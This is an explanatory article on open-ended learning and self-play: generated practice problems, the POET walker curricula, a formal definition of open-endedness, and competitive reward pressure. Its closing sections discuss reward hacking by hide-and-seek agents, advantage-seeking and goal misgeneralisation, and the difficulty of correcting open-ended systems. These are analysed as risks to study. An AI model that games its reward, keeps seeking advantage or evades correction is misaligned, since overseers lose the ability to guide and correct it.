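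When the Conjecturer was rewarded only for difficulty, it learned to write convoluted problems. Eventually more than 80% of them required proving that at least one of several claims was true, compared with under 10% of the original statements. The Solver had more solvable problems to practise on but proved fewer of the original statements. A task can therefore be new and suitably difficult without teaching anything that helps on other tasks.

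To solve this, the researchers added a third copy of the model, the Guide, which scored each practice problem for relevance and clarity. With the Guide, the system proved almost 10% of the 1,346 statements that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. It also overtook a model almost 100 times larger that had four attempts at each statement. Training this way worked better than generating many proofs in parallel without training, which suggests that the starting model does not always strictly limit what training can achieve.

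The pressure disappeared in two other versions of the experiment:

- When the Conjecturer did not learn, the Solver soon mastered the kinds of problem it wrote, leaving fewer to learn from.
- When a different learning algorithm made the Solver's answers almost the same every time, it solved most problems either always or never. The Conjecturer earned nothing for either kind, so it stopped learning.

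Even with the Guide, the curve Bailey and colleagues fitted to their results levels off at 67.1% of the statements proved, compared with 65.5% without it. Their formula always levels off, but it could have done so at 100%. Some of the remaining statements may be impossible to prove, because another language model, rather than a person, screened the set for faulty ones.

### Changing the environment as well

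Living things change the environment that others have to adapt to. Leibo and colleagues give the example of early photosynthesising organisms, which produced most of the oxygen that many later species depend on. The rules of a board game, by contrast, stay the same however well people play. Some researchers have therefore tried to raise the limit on how far agents can improve by letting the environment change along with them.

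The best-known attempt is *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019). Its agents are simulated two-legged walkers, and its environments are two-dimensional obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground. It starts with one untrained walker on flat ground and repeats three steps:

1. Create new courses by randomly altering those that their walkers can already handle. Keep only courses that are neither too easy nor too hard, and prefer those least like earlier ones.
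2. Train each walker on its own course.
3. Test walkers on each other's courses, and replace a course's walker with a copy of any that does better.

A walker solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230. The researchers trained new walkers directly on three hard courses that POET had created and solved, one with gaps, one with rough ground and one with stumps. The best scores in five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The new walkers learned to stop in front of obstacles because they lost 100 points if they fell.

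When walkers could not move between courses, POET solved none of the courses in its hardest category. In one case where moving helped, a walker had learned to shuffle along flat ground on its knees. A copy moved to a course with stumps, where it had to learn to stand up and jump. After returning to the flat course, the copy went on to score 349, compared with 309 for the kneeling walker after the same amount of training.

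The comparison with direct training is biased towards POET, because the test courses were ones that POET had already solved. Direct training might do better on courses that POET never reached. POET also has no opponent that gains when the walker fails, so its results support changing the tasks but don't show that competition is needed to change them.

The original POET stopped producing new solvable challenges after about 20,000 iterations, because a handful of settings described every course and it ran out of new combinations. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced these settings with small neural networks that could generate landscapes of almost any shape. To recognise new kinds of challenge without a predefined list of obstacle types, the program compared how the walkers ranked on each course. A walker that lifts one leg high may come last on flat ground and first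 among stumps, so a course that changes the ranking probably requires different skills.

The researchers measured progress by counting courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for any walker so far and that the system later solved. This count rose almost steadily for all 60,000 iterations of the improved version, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. The researchers attribute the slowdown to harder courses taking longer to solve, not to a shortage of new ones. They still expect obstacle courses to run out eventually, because some landscapes are physically impossible for the walker to cross.

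A system can solve more and more courses without gaining general ability. Wang and colleagues found that their walkers tended to specialise in particular courses, so the system often met new challenges with new specialists. Momennejad and Raileanu (2026) argue more broadly, in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, that systems such as POET and XLand learn to handle variation within one environment or family of generated games but do not transfer their abilities to fundamentally different environments. They propose training systems to build solutions from a small set of reusable operations instead.

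*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), a recent successor, uses a large pretrained model to design tasks by writing the code for new environments. Agents trained this way earned 17% more reward on average and sometimes succeeded at tasks where earlier methods always failed. The designer model also learned to make tasks harder by taking away resources it had supplied. More capable designer models produced better sequences of tasks, so the designer's ability may become the new limit.

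### What "open-ended" means

Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing new and interesting results. Hughes and colleagues make this precise by considering an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

- **Novelty:** however much the observer has seen, some later product will be harder to predict. For every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)], where E means the average.
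- **Learnability:** seeing more products helps. If t < t′ < T, then E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A television showing random noise fails the novelty condition, because an observer who has learned the pattern of the noise has nothing left to discover. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the learnability condition, because earlier channels do not help the observer predict the next one. By the same reasoning, a repeating cycle of rock, paper and scissors stops being novel once the observer has recognised it.

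Because the definition measures what an observer can learn rather than what an agent can do, an endless supply of narrow exploits could satisfy it, as long as earlier exploits helped the observer predict later ones.

A system may also be open-ended only for a limited time. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, a DeepMind agent trained on a later version of XLand with 25 billion possible tasks. It gained new abilities for about a month of training before its progress began to level off. They attribute this to the size of the agent's network and the limited richness of the tasks, since increasing either let the agent handle a wider range of environments. Even a set of 25 billion tasks can lack richness if most are variations on the same few.

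### A fixed score or a rival to beat

Competition differs from many other tasks because the standard for success can rise. Suppose one agent earns a reward for beating a fixed opponent rated 1,000 on the Elo scale, while another earns it for beating a rival that is always as good as itself. The table shows what each would gain by improving by 100 rating points before its opponent could respond:

| Agent's rating | Win rate against the fixed opponent | After gaining 100 points | Win rate against an equal rival | After gaining 100 points |
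|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 64% | 50% | 64% |
| 1,400 | 90.9% | 94.7% | 50% | 64% |
| 1,800 | 99.0% | 99.4% | 50% | 64% |

The same improvement adds 14 percentage points against the fixed opponent at first, but less than half a point later. Against an equal rival it always adds 14 points, though the gain lasts only until the rival catches up. Balduzzi and colleagues accordingly describe self-play as training toward a sequence of objectives rather than one fixed in advance.

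The table is based on the assumption that players can always gain another 100 points. This is not true in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw. Neither can earn the reward for winning, but neither can improve, so a reward that nobody can fully earn does not necessarily push players to develop new abilities.

The pressure to improve can also continue without a rival. An agent rewarded for every metre it walks can always increase its reward by walking further, unless time or its body stops it. A contest can have a fixed standard if the rival stops learning, as OpenAI Five did during its public games.

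An agent can also beat a rival by making it weaker. The hiders that walled the seekers into a corner, for example, could win without getting better at hiding. Rewarding relative success therefore encourages agents to limit their opponents as well as improve themselves.

### From pressure in training to goals in the agent

A common worry in AI safety is that if competitive training always rewards getting further ahead, it would favour agents that keep seeking advantage over agents that stop once they have enough. Outside the game, such an agent might keep gathering resources or disabling rivals when nobody wanted it to.

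This inference moves from the training process to the agent it produces. The pressure comes from the learning algorithm, which compares results and adjusts the weights. For the agent to have a goal of its own, its finished policy would have to steer it towards the same end in new situations. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) makes a similar distinction between the objective that training uses to select a model and any objective that the model pursues. A policy of well-tuned reactions could win many games without an objective of its own.

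There is good evidence that competition pushes agents to improve. In hide-and-seek, hiders went from only running away to building forts, and AlphaStar's newer agents displaced its older ones. But competition does not always remove agents that use a weaker strategy. When hiders needed a very large fort to protect the food, they built a small one and got a lower reward, because the better strategy was too hard to learn.

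The form of the reward also matters. If a win is worth 1 point whatever the margin, an agent gains nothing by extending a safe lead, and extra resources help only if they make winning more likely. OpenAI Five, by contrast, earned reward for having more gold than the other team, so its training directly encouraged a larger lead.

Evidence that agents acquire a lasting goal of seeking advantage is much weaker. The hiders did take away their opponents' options by locking ramps and trapping seekers, but the game rewarded them for it. A better test would separate advantage from reward, for example by putting trained hiders in an arena with no seekers and penalizing them for locking ramps. Hiders that still locked the ramps might be acting only out of habit, but the case for a goal would be stronger if they also found new ways to put the ramps out of reach when their locks stopped working.

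None of the experiments on game-playing agents described here included such a test. The closest are the transfer tasks for hide-and-seek agents, but those agents received further training with new rewards, so the results reflect their skills more than their goals. The escalation came from the training process, and OpenAI Five and the Stratego program Ataraxos stopped improving when their learning stopped, even though people were still looking for ways to beat them.

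Hughes and colleagues discuss two related risks of open-ended systems that act in the world. One is specification gaming, which is much the same as the reward hacking that let hiders escape from the arena. The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong aim. This is closer to the worry about agents that never have enough, but they present it as a danger to study, not a finding from self-play experiments. They note that current open-ended systems act in narrow simulations, and that both dangers become more pressing as systems train in broader settings or keep learning in the real world.

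They also identify a problem that could arise even if agents don't pursue unlimited advantage. People can try to correct an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent by changing its objective, but an open-ended system may have no well-defined objective to change and is unpredictable by design. To guide it, people would need to understand what it produces, which gets harder as its products grow more complex. Even if training eventually levels off, the system could become too hard to understand and guide before it does.
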